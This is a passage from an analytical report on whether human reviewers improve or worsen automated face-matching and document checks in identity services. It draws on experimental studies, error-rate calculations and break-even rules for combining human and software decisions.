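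| Carragher and colleagues, new experiment | Simulated | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance* | Simulated | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| Kokje and colleagues, answer beside the faces | Real | 88.3% | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| Kokje and colleagues, answer after a disagreement | Real | 88.3% | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The figures for people in the last two rows come partly from adding up the published shares of each kind of error. The 88.3% is people's score on their first answers, before any advice. Every group improved by at least four percentage points with advice, but only the last group beat the software, by less than one percentage point.

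In the new experiment by Carragher and colleagues, the average participant caught more than half of the software's errors but still made the overall result worse. The software gave 38 right answers and two wrong ones across 40 pairs. The average participant corrected about 1.1 of the wrong answers but overrode about 2.6 of the right ones. That left 93% of the right answers unchanged, but because right answers were 19 times as common as wrong ones, even a low rate of wrongful overrides introduced more errors than the corrections removed.

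People who said beforehand that they trusted the software typically gained 10 percentage points in accuracy from its advice, compared with about 6 for those who did not. But they corrected fewer of its two errors, 1.06 on average against 1.33. A reviewer who accepted every answer from the software would have scored 95%, higher than most participants, but would have caught none of its errors.

Of the 160 participants, 37 beat the software, and 15 of them made no mistakes. Those who equalled or beat it had been better at matching faces without help (86% against 79% for the rest), and participants who trusted the software more also tended to score higher with its advice. Selecting reviewers for both qualities might therefore work. However, a person could beat the software by correcting one error and accepting its other answers, so a second test would be needed to tell skill from luck. Only 12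 participants expected to improve on the software, predicting that they would score above 95% with its help.

Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* to see how efficiently people combined the software's answers with their own judgement. People's performance was consistent with some of the least efficient ways of combining the two.

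These accuracy scores count a false accept and a false reject equally, which limits their use to a service that cares more about stopping impostors than about inconveniencing customers. In all the experiments in the table, half or nearly half of the pairs were mismatches. Reviewers who lowered accuracy could still be worth having if they stopped enough impostors, but the service could also stop more impostors by raising the match threshold.

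### Judging before seeing the answer

The software's answer cannot influence a reviewer's first decision if the reviewer makes it before seeing that answer, but the reviewer may change the decision afterwards. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and gave an answer. They then saw the simulated software's answer and could change their own, but could not look at the faces again.

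Participants switched from a wrong answer to the software's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to its wrong one 138 times. Overall, switching made them more accurate, and those who had seen the faces for only two seconds gained most. But the software's errors still misled some participants, even though they had judged the faces first. When the software was wrong, people who had only been guessing changed to its answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been certain. Participants also kept many of their own wrong answers, which is why their final accuracy was more than 13 percentage points below the software's.

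Kokje and colleagues let 80 participants choose when to see the software's advice. They asked for it on about a quarter of the pairs, presumably when they were unsure, and were then more likely to follow it than people who saw it automatically. On the other pairs, they avoided the software's errors but also missed its correct answers. Overall accuracy did not change. Another group could ask for a similarity score. They seem to have done so mainly when they doubted the software, and seeing the score did not resolve their doubt even when the software was right.

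In the last experiment, 86 people first judged each pair of faces unaided and saw the software's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The table compares this method with showing the answer beside the faces from the start.

| Mistake, as a share of all pairs | Answer beside the faces | Answer only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Went against a right answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Followed a wrong answer | 2.12% | 0.90% |
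| Had already made the same mistake as the software | – | 1.92% |
| Total | 7.70% | 6.83% |

When people disagreed with the software, they changed their answer 59% of the time if the software was right, but only 16% of the time if it was wrong. This suggests that they were weighing the evidence again and not just giving in.

A person who judges first gets no warning if they make the same mistake as the software. As a result, 38% of the software's errors went uncorrected when people judged first, compared with 28% when they saw its answer from the start. Judging first was still slightly more accurate because people wrongly overrode the software less often, but reviewers are usually there to catch the software's errors.

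The lead over the software alone was also tiny, about 23 answers out of 3,440, and total accuracy did not reliably differ between the two arrangements. Withholding the software's answer keeps the reviewer's first judgement independent, but not the final one. To keep that independence, a service could record the first judgement and combine it with the software's using a fixed rule, without asking the reviewer to decide again.

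### Professional reviewers and documents

The participants in these experiments were students and other volunteers, who had little to lose from a mistake. People who work with face recognition every day might learn where it fails, or might stop looking closely because it is nearly always right. Some evidence from passport staff is discouraging, though it comes from a different task. Fysh and Bindemann describe a study in which software searched a large database for faces resembling a passport applicant's and gave staff the eight closest. The software reliably found the matching person, but staff made mistakes when choosing among the eight, which limited the overall accuracy.

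Nearly all of this work concerns faces, so its figures should not be applied to document checks. Document software can give a specific reason for refusing a document, such as a birth date that differs from the one in the barcode, and a reviewer can check that reason much more easily than a similarity score. But remote reviewers will often be unsure about a document, and in the face experiments people who were unsure were the most likely to follow a wrong answer from the machine.

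A service that plants test cases to measure its reviewers' error rates could also use them to measure how seeing the software's answer affects those rates. It would show the answer to half the reviewers and hide it from the rest, then compare how many fakes each group passes and how many genuine documents each refuses. The test cases need to include fakes that the software has wrongly passed, because those are the ones the reviewer is there to catch.

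## How reviewers do on the cases the machine gets wrong

Face recognition software turns away the impostors who would have been easy to spot, so a reviewer who checks only the applicants it accepts sees impostors who look a lot like the document's owner, at least by the software's measure. If the threshold lets through 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people, the reviewer sees only the most similar 0.001% of those pairs.

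*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* predicted in 2022 that false matches from software set for high security would be rare and much harder for people to detect. A person can usually see what caused a wrongful refusal, which is often a poor image, an injury, makeup or a face mask. Earlier research had found that people and software do best together, but that benefit probably came from people correcting wrongful refusals, so the paper recommended measuring the two kinds of error separately.

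### False matches from four commercial systems

Edakoth and colleagues directly tested how well people catch false matches. They used good photographs of about 2,100 people and four commercial algorithms, each of which wrongly rejected no more than 1% of genuine pairs. Each algorithm compared these people with one another, which gave roughly two million pairs. The researchers used the scores to find the thresholds at which each algorithm would accept 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million pairs of different people.

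These four thresholds divide the false matches into three bands. Pairs in the strictest band would pass even if a service set the software to accept only 1 in 100,000 pairs of different people. I calculate that there were only about 20 such pairs for each algorithm.

 Edakoth and colleagues took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band, with one substitution to avoid showing the same person twice.

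Each of the 801 untrained volunteers judged one algorithm's nine false matches, mixed with three genuine pairs, on a tablet with no time limit. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from certain that the photographs showed different people to certain that they showed the same person.

The table shows how many false matches the reviewers accepted. The rates for the separate algorithms (A to D) and the overall rate in the middle band are calculated from the published d' and c.

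| Share of different-person pairs the software would accept | All | A | B | C | D | d' (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 6% | 7% | 11% | 10% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 16% | 24% | 29% | 17% | 1.24 |

Most of the extra difficulty came in the strictest band, since d' did not reliably differ between the other two. People score a d' between 1.64 and 1.75 on the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose pairs human experts helped choose. Software set strictly therefore seems to find lookalikes that are harder to tell apart than the ones people pick.

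At the strictest settings, the share of false matches people detected fell from 91.5% to 79%, so the share they missed more than doubled. The paper mistakenly says at one point that detection fell by more than half.

The response criterion (c) also fell, from 0.46 to 0.18, which Edakoth and colleagues interpret as a weaker lean towards "different people". But the volunteers saw the pairs in random order and could not have known which band a pair came from. Each value of c is also calculated from the same answers to the genuine pairs, so any rise in false accepts lowers c by half as much as it lowers d'. The fall in c is therefore not evidence that people became less cautious.

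In the strictest band, volunteers accepted nearly twice as many of algorithm C's false matches as algorithm A's, although the two algorithms were similarly accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider both how many errors an algorithm makes and how well people can catch them. Their advice is sensible, but this ranking is weak evidence for choosing between products. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs to each band, so one very close lookalike could have made C look worse, and in the middle band the four algorithms did not reliably differ. The effect of strictness is more convincing, because people did worst in the strictest band with all four algorithms.

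### Applying these rates to real reviewers

The volunteers recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs. These pairs were unusually hard, because the researchers had chosen the three lowest-scoring genuine pairs above each algorithm's 1-in-a-million threshold. The algorithms still scored them as more alike than any of the false matches. Several pairs appeared in more than one algorithm's set, so the 67% comes from only six different pairs. A service can't infer from this that its reviewers would refuse a third of ordinary customers. With easier genuine pairs, d' would also have been higher in every band.

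The false accept rates are more useful, but several features of the experiment probably made them too low. For example, three-quarters of the pairs were mismatches, whereas a reviewer of accepted applicants would rarely see one. At a d' of 1.24, people with no bias towards accepting or rejecting would accept about 27% of the strictest false matches. If they were as biased towards accepting as the students were late in a session of 1,000 comparisons (a c of −0.46), they would accept about 44%.

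Unlike these volunteers, reviewers at work often see the software's decision, which can sway them, and rarely get such good photographs. The pool of 2,100 people was also small, and a database of millions would contain closer lookalikes. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse on false matches that pass a threshold stricter than 1 in a million.

On the other hand, the researchers chose the most similar pairs in each band, so a typical false match from the same band should be easier to spot. Trained examiners would probably also do better. These advantages may not offset the difference in prevalence, and 79% is more likely to be too high than too low for untrained reviewers working through a long queue of accepted customers.

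### Finding a face in a list

Selection by software has a stronger effect when the software searches a whole database. A passport office does this to find people applying for a second passport under another name. The software compares the new photograph with every existing passport and shows a reviewer a candidate list of the closest faces. Here a match suggests fraud. A reviewer who misses one may let a fraudster through, and a reviewer who wrongly matches the applicant to someone else's photograph casts suspicion on an honest person.

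*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) recreated this task with real Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, the commercial software Cognitec DBScan searched more than a million photographs and returned the eight closest faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They then asked people which face, if any, was the applicant's.

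In the first experiment, 36 students were right on 45% of lists for adult applicants, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The second compared passport staff with untrained people and allowed 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | Number tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

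The passport officers used this software every day and checked about 60 lists on average, yet did no better than untrained people. Their length of service made no difference. Someone who answered "not in the list" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers, but would have missed every fraud.

The examiners did about 20 percentage points better, mainly because they picked the wrong face less often. They were just as likely as the others to say that the applicant was absent when an earlier photograph of the applicant was present. The size of their advantage is uncertain because there were only seven examiners. The study also could not separate the effect of training from that of natural ability.

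People chosen for natural ability do about as well. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023), seven super-recognisers scored 76% on the same test. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023) screened 1,600 Australian police employees and tested 38 of the best, who averaged 65%. The 11 who met a stricter standard averaged 73%. Even the strongest groups were wrong on about a quarter of the lists.

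Ageing caused part of the difficulty, since the two photographs of an adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But it can't explain why people also did badly when the applicant was not in the list. White and colleagues conclude that software searching a huge database finds strangers who are harder to tell apart from the applicant than those researchers had picked by hand for earlier tests.

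One unexpected result fits that explanation. People were more accurate with non-white applicants than with white ones (52% against 48%), although earlier studies had found that people make more errors on faces of a different race from their own. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had far more faces to search for a close lookalike of a white applicant. White and colleagues did not design the experiment to test this, and other explanations are possible.

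A list also gives the reviewer several chances to be wrong. If people judged each face in a list of eight separately and wrongly accepted 8.5% of the strangers (the rate in Edakoth's loosest band), they would pick someone from about half of the lists that contained no match. This is only a rough estimate, because people probably compare the faces with one another instead.

The experiment was easier than real screening in one important way, because half of the lists contained a match. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, and people would probably overlook more matches if matches were that rare.

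The software was typical of its time. In a benchmark from that period, it placed the right person among the top eight about 90% of the time when searching 1.6 million police photographs. By 2018, at least 28 developers had algorithms that beat the best one from late 2013, according to NIST. With good portraits, the most accurate missed fewer than 0.2% of the people who were in a database of 12 million. The 2015 study is therefore weak evidence of how often current software would put the right person on the list.

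It is less clear how people would do with lists from current software. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) gave 180 untrained people lists of 50 faces ranked by a newer algorithm. Participants were right on 67% of lists when the faces appeared in a grid, and on 56% or 57% when they appeared one at a time or in columns of four. When the person they were looking for was not on the list, participants still picked someone from 28% of the grids and about 40% of the other lists.

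Those scores are higher than the passport officers', but the tasks differed too much to attribute the difference to the software. Participants studied the face for five seconds before seeing the list, though they could bring the face back to compare them side by side. Some of the faces were AI-generated, and the experiment used only 500 images, so the strangers may have looked less alike than those from a national database.

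### Fewer errors, but harder ones

As software improves, a service can set a stricter threshold without refusing many more genuine customers. Reviewers then see fewer false matches, but the remaining ones are harder to spot. Edakoth and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that newer algorithms can make human review harder.

The table combines their error rates with the number of impostors, out of a million chosen at random, that software would pass at each setting. One impostor in the million would be too similar to fall in any of the tested bands, so the last figure is a range.

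| Share of random impostors the software accepts | Passed by the software | Also passed by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | about 12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 2 or 3 |

Stricter settings let far fewer impostors through overall, even though a reviewer is more likely to miss any particular false match. Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings could increase the risk where a service relies on human oversight, but the reviewer's higher miss rate is no reason to loosen the threshold. It does mean that the reviewer contributes much less, catching 7 or 8 impostors in a million at the strictest setting shown, compared with about 910 at the loosest. Impostors who choose lookalikes would get through more often at every setting.

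Still, untrained people caught about four in five of the hardest false matches in the experiment, so they cannot have been judging similarity exactly as the software does. People can use scars and other marks that an algorithm may ignore. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, found a more striking difference when they edited photographs of men to look female. Five of the six commercial systems they tested still matched at least 93% of these images to another photograph of the same man. These matches were correct, but most people would have rejected the pairs at once.

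On ordinary pairs, people and software agree more. Hancock and colleagues compared the systems' scores with how often people judged each pair correctly. For pairs showing different people, the average correlation was 0.27 between people and systems and 0.57 between two systems. So when one system gets such a pair wrong, a second system is more likely than a person to get it wrong too, but the pair is also somewhat harder than average for people.

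Towler and colleagues found an even larger difference in a forensic test. The different-person pairs that ten freely available networks scored as more alike tended to look less alike to people, with an average correlation of −0.19 across only seven pairs. If this held generally, people should catch false matches more easily as the threshold rises, but Edakoth's volunteers found it harder. The weak positive correlation in Hancock's study fits Edakoth's results better. Strict software leaves reviewers with harder pairs, but many still contain differences that a person can see.

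## When adding a reviewer raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Reviewers correct some of the software's mistakes and reverse some of its right decisions. Right decisions usually far outnumber mistakes, so a reviewer who catches most of the mistakes can still lower accuracy.

### The break-even rule

Let e be the share of reviewed cases that the software gets wrong. The reviewer reverses a share r of those errors and a share w of the software's correct decisions. As a share of all reviewed cases, review removes r × e errors and adds w × (1 − e) new ones, so it raises accuracy only if:

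r × e > w × (1 − e)

A reviewer raises accuracy only if w, the share of the software's right decisions that the reviewer reverses, stays below r × e / (1 − e), where e is the software's error rate and r is the share of its errors that the reviewer reverses. If the software is wrong on 3% of cases and the reviewer reverses 80% of its errors, the limit is 0.80 × 0.03 / 0.97, or about 2.5%. In 10,000 cases, that reviewer would correct 240 of the 300 errors, but reversing 240 of the 9,700 right decisions would cancel the benefit.

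| Software wrong on | Limit on w if r is 80% | Limit on w if r is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of cases | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 8.9% | 11% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% | 0.1% |

Few people could stay under the lower limits if they judged every case afresh. Even the seven super-recognisers who took the long Glasgow test wrongly rejected 3% of the genuine pairs. Carragher and colleagues tested volunteers with simulated software that was wrong 5% of the time. The volunteers reversed about 55% of its errors, so they could raise accuracy only if w, the share of its right answers they reversed, was below 2.9%. It was 7%, and accuracy fell.

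When an automated check makes many errors, a reviewer has more room to improve the results, but may not do so. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, collected 1,640 written statements, some of them false, about people's plans for the coming week. A program estimated how likely each statement was to be false. Other people then saw the estimate on a slider, which they could move to any position.

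The program was wrong on 31% of the statements that people reviewed. Reviewers reversed 54% of its errors, so they could have reversed up to 24% of its correct decisions without lowering accuracy, but they reversed 53% of them. Because they overrode correct and incorrect decisions almost equally often, accuracy fell from 69% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve.

Reviewers lowered accuracy mostly by believing false statements. The program alone caught 76% of them, and the program with reviewers caught 25%. When Kleinberg and Verschuere let people adjust the program's estimate by no more than ten points out of a hundred, accuracy stayed at 67%, mainly because people could seldom reverse a decision. Without the program's estimate, people scored 50%, which is no better than chance, so they had nothing to add. Reviewers of faces and documents do better than chance, so they should reduce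 accuracy less.

### Reviewing what the software accepts

When a reviewer checks only acceptances, e is the share of accepted applicants who are frauds. The volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues rejected 79% of the false matches from the strictest settings (r = 0.79) and 33% of the genuine pairs (w = 0.33). At those rates, review raises accuracy only when e exceeds w / (r + w), which is 0.33 / 1.12, or about 29%. If a service accepted that many frauds, replacing its software would help more than adding reviewers.

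That calculation treats a false accept and a false reject as equally harmful. If a false accept costs k times as much as a false reject, review pays when:

k × r × e > w × (1 − e)

With k at 100, review is worthwhile once about 0.4% of the acceptances are false. These figures are only illustrative, because the genuine pairs in that experiment were unusually hard and w would be much lower for ordinary customers. If reviewers refused 6% of genuine customers, as the Sydney passport officers did in their live test, the break-even point would be about 7% with equal costs and 0.08% with k at 100.

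Good face recognition software accepts far fewer frauds than that. In the earlier example based on Shufti's error rate, the software accepted one impostor for every 500,000 applicants. Even with w at 6%, a false accept would have to cost nearly 40,000 times as much as a false reject to justify reviewing every acceptance.

Document software leaves more errors for a reviewer to find. Nobody has published r and w for people reviewing its decisions. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the fakes it passes (r = 50%) and refuses 5% of the genuine documents (w = 5%), and 1% of applicants present fakes. Reviewing the acceptances of DVS 5, a product tested in the US government's rally, would then be worthwhile if a false accept did at least about 70 times as much harm as a false reject. For DVS 6, which passed far fewer fakes, the ratio would have to be about 1,100, so a reviewer who helps with DVS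 5 could do more harm than good with DVS 6.

Telling reviewers to override the software only when they are nearly certain would prevent most of the harm, but also most of the benefit. Suppose 3% of acceptances were false and reviewers distinguished them from genuine ones as well as the volunteers did in the strictest band (a d' of 1.24). Under the usual normal-curve model, the most accurate policy would reverse about 1.5% of the software's errors and 0.03% of its correct decisions, raising accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points.

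### Reviewing what the software refuses

Reviewing refusals is more likely to raise accuracy, because many refused applicants are honest. The service in the earlier example refused 1,485 honest applicants. If it also refused all 100 frauds, the software would be wrong on 94% of the cases its reviewers saw. Almost any review would then raise accuracy, even by a reviewer who accepted everybody.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether adding a reviewer helps. A reviewer with the Sydney officers' error rates would clear about 1,396 wrongly rejected honest applicants, but also 14 frauds. If a false accept does 100 times as much harm as a false reject, those 14 frauds do as much harm as 1,400 wrongful refusals, which almost exactly cancels the benefit.

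Real reviewers could do better than that, because refused impostors and the causes of wrongful refusals are often easy to spot. They could also do worse, because an image too poor for the software may also be too poor for the reviewer, and a reviewer who expects most refusals to be wrong may start accepting people too readily.

### Requiring both to accept, or only one

A service can have the person and the software judge each applicant independently and combine their answers with a fixed rule, rather than letting the reviewer make the final decision. It can accept an applicant only if both accept, or accept if either does.

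Suppose the software has a false accept rate of 5% and a false reject rate of 3%. The reviewer has the rates of 14% and 6% from the live test of passport officers. If their errors are unrelated, the probabilities multiply. When both must accept, a fraud has to pass both checks:

False accept rate = 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7%

A genuine applicant is refused if either check fails:

False reject rate = 0.03 + 0.06 − (0.03 × 0.06) = 8.8%

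When either the automated check or the reviewer can accept an applicant alone, the formulas for the two error rates swap. The false accept rate is 0.05 + 0.14 − (0.05 × 0.14), or 18.3%, and the false reject rate is 0.03 × 0.06, or 0.2%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 applicants, 100 of them fraudulent.

| Rule | False accept rate | False reject rate | Frauds passed (of 100) | Genuine applicants refused (of 9,900) |
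|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 5% | 3% | 5 | 297 |
| Reviewer alone | 14% | 6% | 14 | 594 |
| Both must accept | 0.7% | 8.8% | about 1 | 873 |
| Either may accept | 18.3% | 0.2% | 18 | 18 |

Letting either the software or the reviewer accept someone produces the fewest mistakes in total, but only because frauds are rare. In this example, it is the best of the three arrangements that use the software if a false accept is less than about 21 times as harmful as a false reject. Requiring both to accept is best if a false accept is more than about 134 times as harmful. Between those values, the software alone is best.

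Combining a strong check with a weaker one can easily lower accuracy. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* describes two automated tests, one that is wrong once in 100 times and another that is wrong once in 1,000. These rates apply to both genuine users and impostors. With 100,000 genuine users and 100,000 impostors, the stronger test alone makes 200 errors. Using both tests produces 1,100 errors, whether people have to pass both tests or just one.

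Daugman concludes that the weaker test must be adjusted before it can help. If both tests must accept, the weaker one must reject very few genuine users. Daugman limits its false reject rate to twice the stronger test's error rate, but by his own formulas, the total error rate rises once the false reject rate exceeds roughly the stronger test's error rate. This agrees with the break-even rule, because requiring both tests to accept lets the reviewer veto acceptances.

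The service could have tightened the software's threshold instead of adding a reviewer. If its scores follow normal curves, the software in the table would by itself have a false accept rate of about 1.5% at a false reject rate of 8.8%. Adding the reviewer therefore lowers the false accept rate from about 1.5% to 0.7%, rather than from 5%.

### When people and software make the same mistakes

The 0.7% figure holds only if the reviewer catches frauds the software missed as easily as any other fraud. If the frauds that fool the software also tend to fool people, more get through. The table keeps the reviewer's overall false accept rate at 14% and changes only how often the reviewer accepts frauds the software has already passed.

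| Share of the software's false accepts that the reviewer also accepts | False accept rate when both must accept |
|---|---|
| 14% (unrelated errors) | 0.7% |
| 30% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

If the reviewer accepts 30% of the frauds that the software misses, tightening the software's threshold would have worked at least as well as adding the reviewer. If the reviewer accepts 100% of them, the service refuses more honest people and stops no extra frauds. That reviewer could still do respectably in an ordinary test by accepting only about 9% of the frauds that the software catches. Testing the reviewer and the software separately therefore cannot predict how well they will work together.

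Reviewers probably make some of the same errors as the software, because the false matches that Edakoth and colleagues collected at the strictest settings were also the hardest for people. Showing reviewers the software's answer can increase this overlap, as it did in the experiment by Carragher and colleagues.

When both the person and the software must accept an applicant, and they refuse the same honest people, the combined false reject rate falls below 8.8% and could fall as low as 6%. When either may accept, overlapping errors let through fewer frauds than the 18.3% calculated above, but more honest applicants fail both checks.

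### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Selective review is meant to send people the cases that the software gets wrong more often. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests using it for face matching because FaceNet's errors clustered near its match threshold.

Suppose software makes 300 errors in 10,000 cases, and 200 of them are among the 1,000 cases nearest the threshold. If a reviewer who reverses 80% of errors and 6% of correct decisions checked every case, they would correct 240 errors but create 582, raising the total from 300 to 642. If they reviewed only the 1,000 uncertain cases, they would correct 160 errors and create 48, lowering the total to 188.

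But cases that are hard for the software may be hard for people too. If the reviewer reversed only 60% of the software's errors in the uncertain group and 25% of its correct decisions, the total would rise to 380. Kleinberg and Verschuere found no benefit from this kind of selection. On the 101 statements the program was least sure about, it was right 56% of the time alone and 49% of the time after people freely adjusted its estimates.

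Selective review gave better results with photographs. *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection* (Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues, 2024) used answers from 787 people who compared a suspect photograph with a trusted one of the same person. Some suspect photographs were morphs, some had been retouched, and some had another face swapped in. Participants saw each pair for 15 seconds, said whether the suspect photograph was genuine and rated their confidence. They did not see the algorithm's answer, which the researchers combined with theirs afterwards.

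There were two tests of 60 pairs. The table gives results for the first, in which half of the suspect photographs were manipulated. The error rates and d' are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Accuracy | Manipulated photographs passed | Genuine photographs refused | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 65.5% | 26% | 43% | 0.82 |
| Algorithm alone | 75.0% | 10% | 40% | 1.53 |
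| Simple average of both | 68.1% | 24% | 40% | 0.96 |
| Selective review | 79.1% | 17% | 25% | 1.63 |
| Rule learned from the other test | 79.0% | 37% | 5% | 1.95 |

For the simple average, Ibsen and colleagues turned each person's answer and confidence into a score between 0.1 (certainly manipulated) and 1 (certainly genuine). They averaged this with the algorithm's score and accepted the photograph if the average was above 0.5. If the algorithm gave a photograph 0.3 and a person was certain it was genuine, the average was 0.65 and the photograph passed. This method let people, who were often wrong, outweigh the more accurate algorithm on any pair, even when its score was fairly decisive. That is probably why the average did only slightly better than people alone.

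Selective review used the same averaging, but only when the algorithm's score fell just below 0.5. Ibsen and colleagues set the range so that people would judge about 20% of the photographs. Reviewers could overturn a narrow refusal, but not an acceptance or a refusal with a lower score. Since the algorithm was refusing 40% of genuine photographs, there were many wrongful refusals to correct.

Selective review improved accuracy, but it let through 17% of manipulated photographs, up from 10% with the algorithm alone, an increase that would matter to a passport office. With a looser threshold, the algorithm might have done nearly as well without reviewers. On the normal-curve model, it could have refused the same 25% of genuine photographs while passing about 20% of the manipulated ones, for an accuracy of about 78%. The test included only 30 manipulated photographs, so the difference between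 17% and 20% is too small to rely on.

The learned rule is better evidence that adding people helped, because its d' was clearly higher than the algorithm's. It used machine learning to weight each score. It also passed more than a third of the manipulated photographs, perhaps because three-quarters of its training photographs were genuine. A service would need to retrain or adjust such a rule for its own mix of cases and its own costs.

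On the second test, where a quarter of the suspect photographs were manipulated, selective review reached 79.8% accuracy and the learned rule 84.8%. The algorithm alone scored 75.0%, no better than accepting every photograph. Using only the best people would have helped, but not enough to replace the algorithm. The top 5%, picked by their results on the other test, scored 70% on the first test and 74% on the second.

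### Averaging works better between near equals

Simple averaging has worked much better when the person and the software are about equally good. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 57 forensic facial examiners 20 very difficult pairs of photographs and up to three months to compare them. The examiners rated each pair on a seven-point scale. The researchers converted the algorithms' similarity scores to the same range and averaged them with the examiners' ratings.

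Accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The median examiner scored 0.93 and the best algorithm 0.96. Averaging an examiner's scores with that algorithm's gave a median AUC of 1.0, which was better than averaging two examiners' scores. Adding an algorithm that scored 0.76 by itself helped as much as adding a second examiner, but adding the weakest algorithm, at 0.68, gave no improvement.

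A service could still make errors with a perfect AUC if it chose the wrong threshold. Each score was also based on only 96 comparisons, because the test had 12 same-person pairs and eight different-person pairs. The algorithm's 0.96 means that in four of those comparisons it rated the different-person pair as more similar than the same-person pair. Few identity services could give an examiner weeks to judge a customer. NIST, whose researchers led the work, said that forensic casework did not yet combine examiners and algorithms in this way.

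The later study *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) tested how close in accuracy a person and a machine have to be for combining their judgments to help. It used existing answers on 84 pairs from 73 people, ranging from students to forensic examiners, and from a 2015 neural network with an AUC of 0.947. Averaging a person's answers with the network's tended to help when the person's AUC was no more than 0.092 below the network's, so adding a person with an AUC of 0.86 could still improve on the network alone.

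When the researchers averaged each person's score with the network's, the mean rose to 0.962, but about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the network alone. When they used only the network's score in place of people beyond the 0.092 limit, the mean rose to 0.969 and no result was worse than the network's. On the 20 pairs from 2018, averaging all 184 participants with the best algorithm gave a mean of 0.944, slightly below the algorithm's own score. Selecting people raised the mean to 0.975.

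Phillips and colleagues chose the limit using the same answers on which they measured the improvement, so the gain would probably be smaller with new cases. The limit also varied, reaching 0.188 on the 20-pair test. A service cannot use either number and would have to test its reviewers and its own software on the same material. Current face recognition software makes far fewer errors than a network from 2015, so fewer people are close enough to it in accuracy to help, and there are fewer errors for them to correct.

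Another weakness of averaging confidence ratings is that it gives more weight to reviewers who use the ends of the scale. Towler and colleagues found that super-recognisers answer quickly, with high confidence and a lean towards "same person", while forensic examiners are slower and moderate their confidence. The two groups are similarly accurate, but a simple average would give more weight to the super-recognisers. Adjusting each reviewer's ratings to match their past accuracy would reduce that problem.

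### Evidence from other kinds of work

The losses in face matching fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks from medical diagnosis to spotting fake reviews. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

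| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

Two experiments by Cabrera and others, described by Vaccaro and colleagues, illustrate the last two rows. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with its help, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

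On that pattern, adding ordinary reviewers to good face recognition software should lower accuracy. The prediction for documents is less clear, and adding a specialist to one of the weaker products might well raise accuracy. The experiments varied enormously, so the average doesn't reliably predict what would happen in any particular service. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference.

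A later reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis is somewhat more hopeful. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10 of the papers had told any participants whether their answers were right. With this feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12), and without it they did worse (by 0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. Explanations seemed to help only when people also got feedback, and were associated with a loss of 0.31 without it.

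None of the experiments tested the effect of feedback by giving it to some people and withholding it from others, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Berger and colleagues also note that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. Feedback in identity services is delayed or unreliable.

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Results have been better when a formula combined independent judgements. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI made different mistakes. An identity service that used this method would get the same benefit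 only if its reviewers and its software also missed different frauds.

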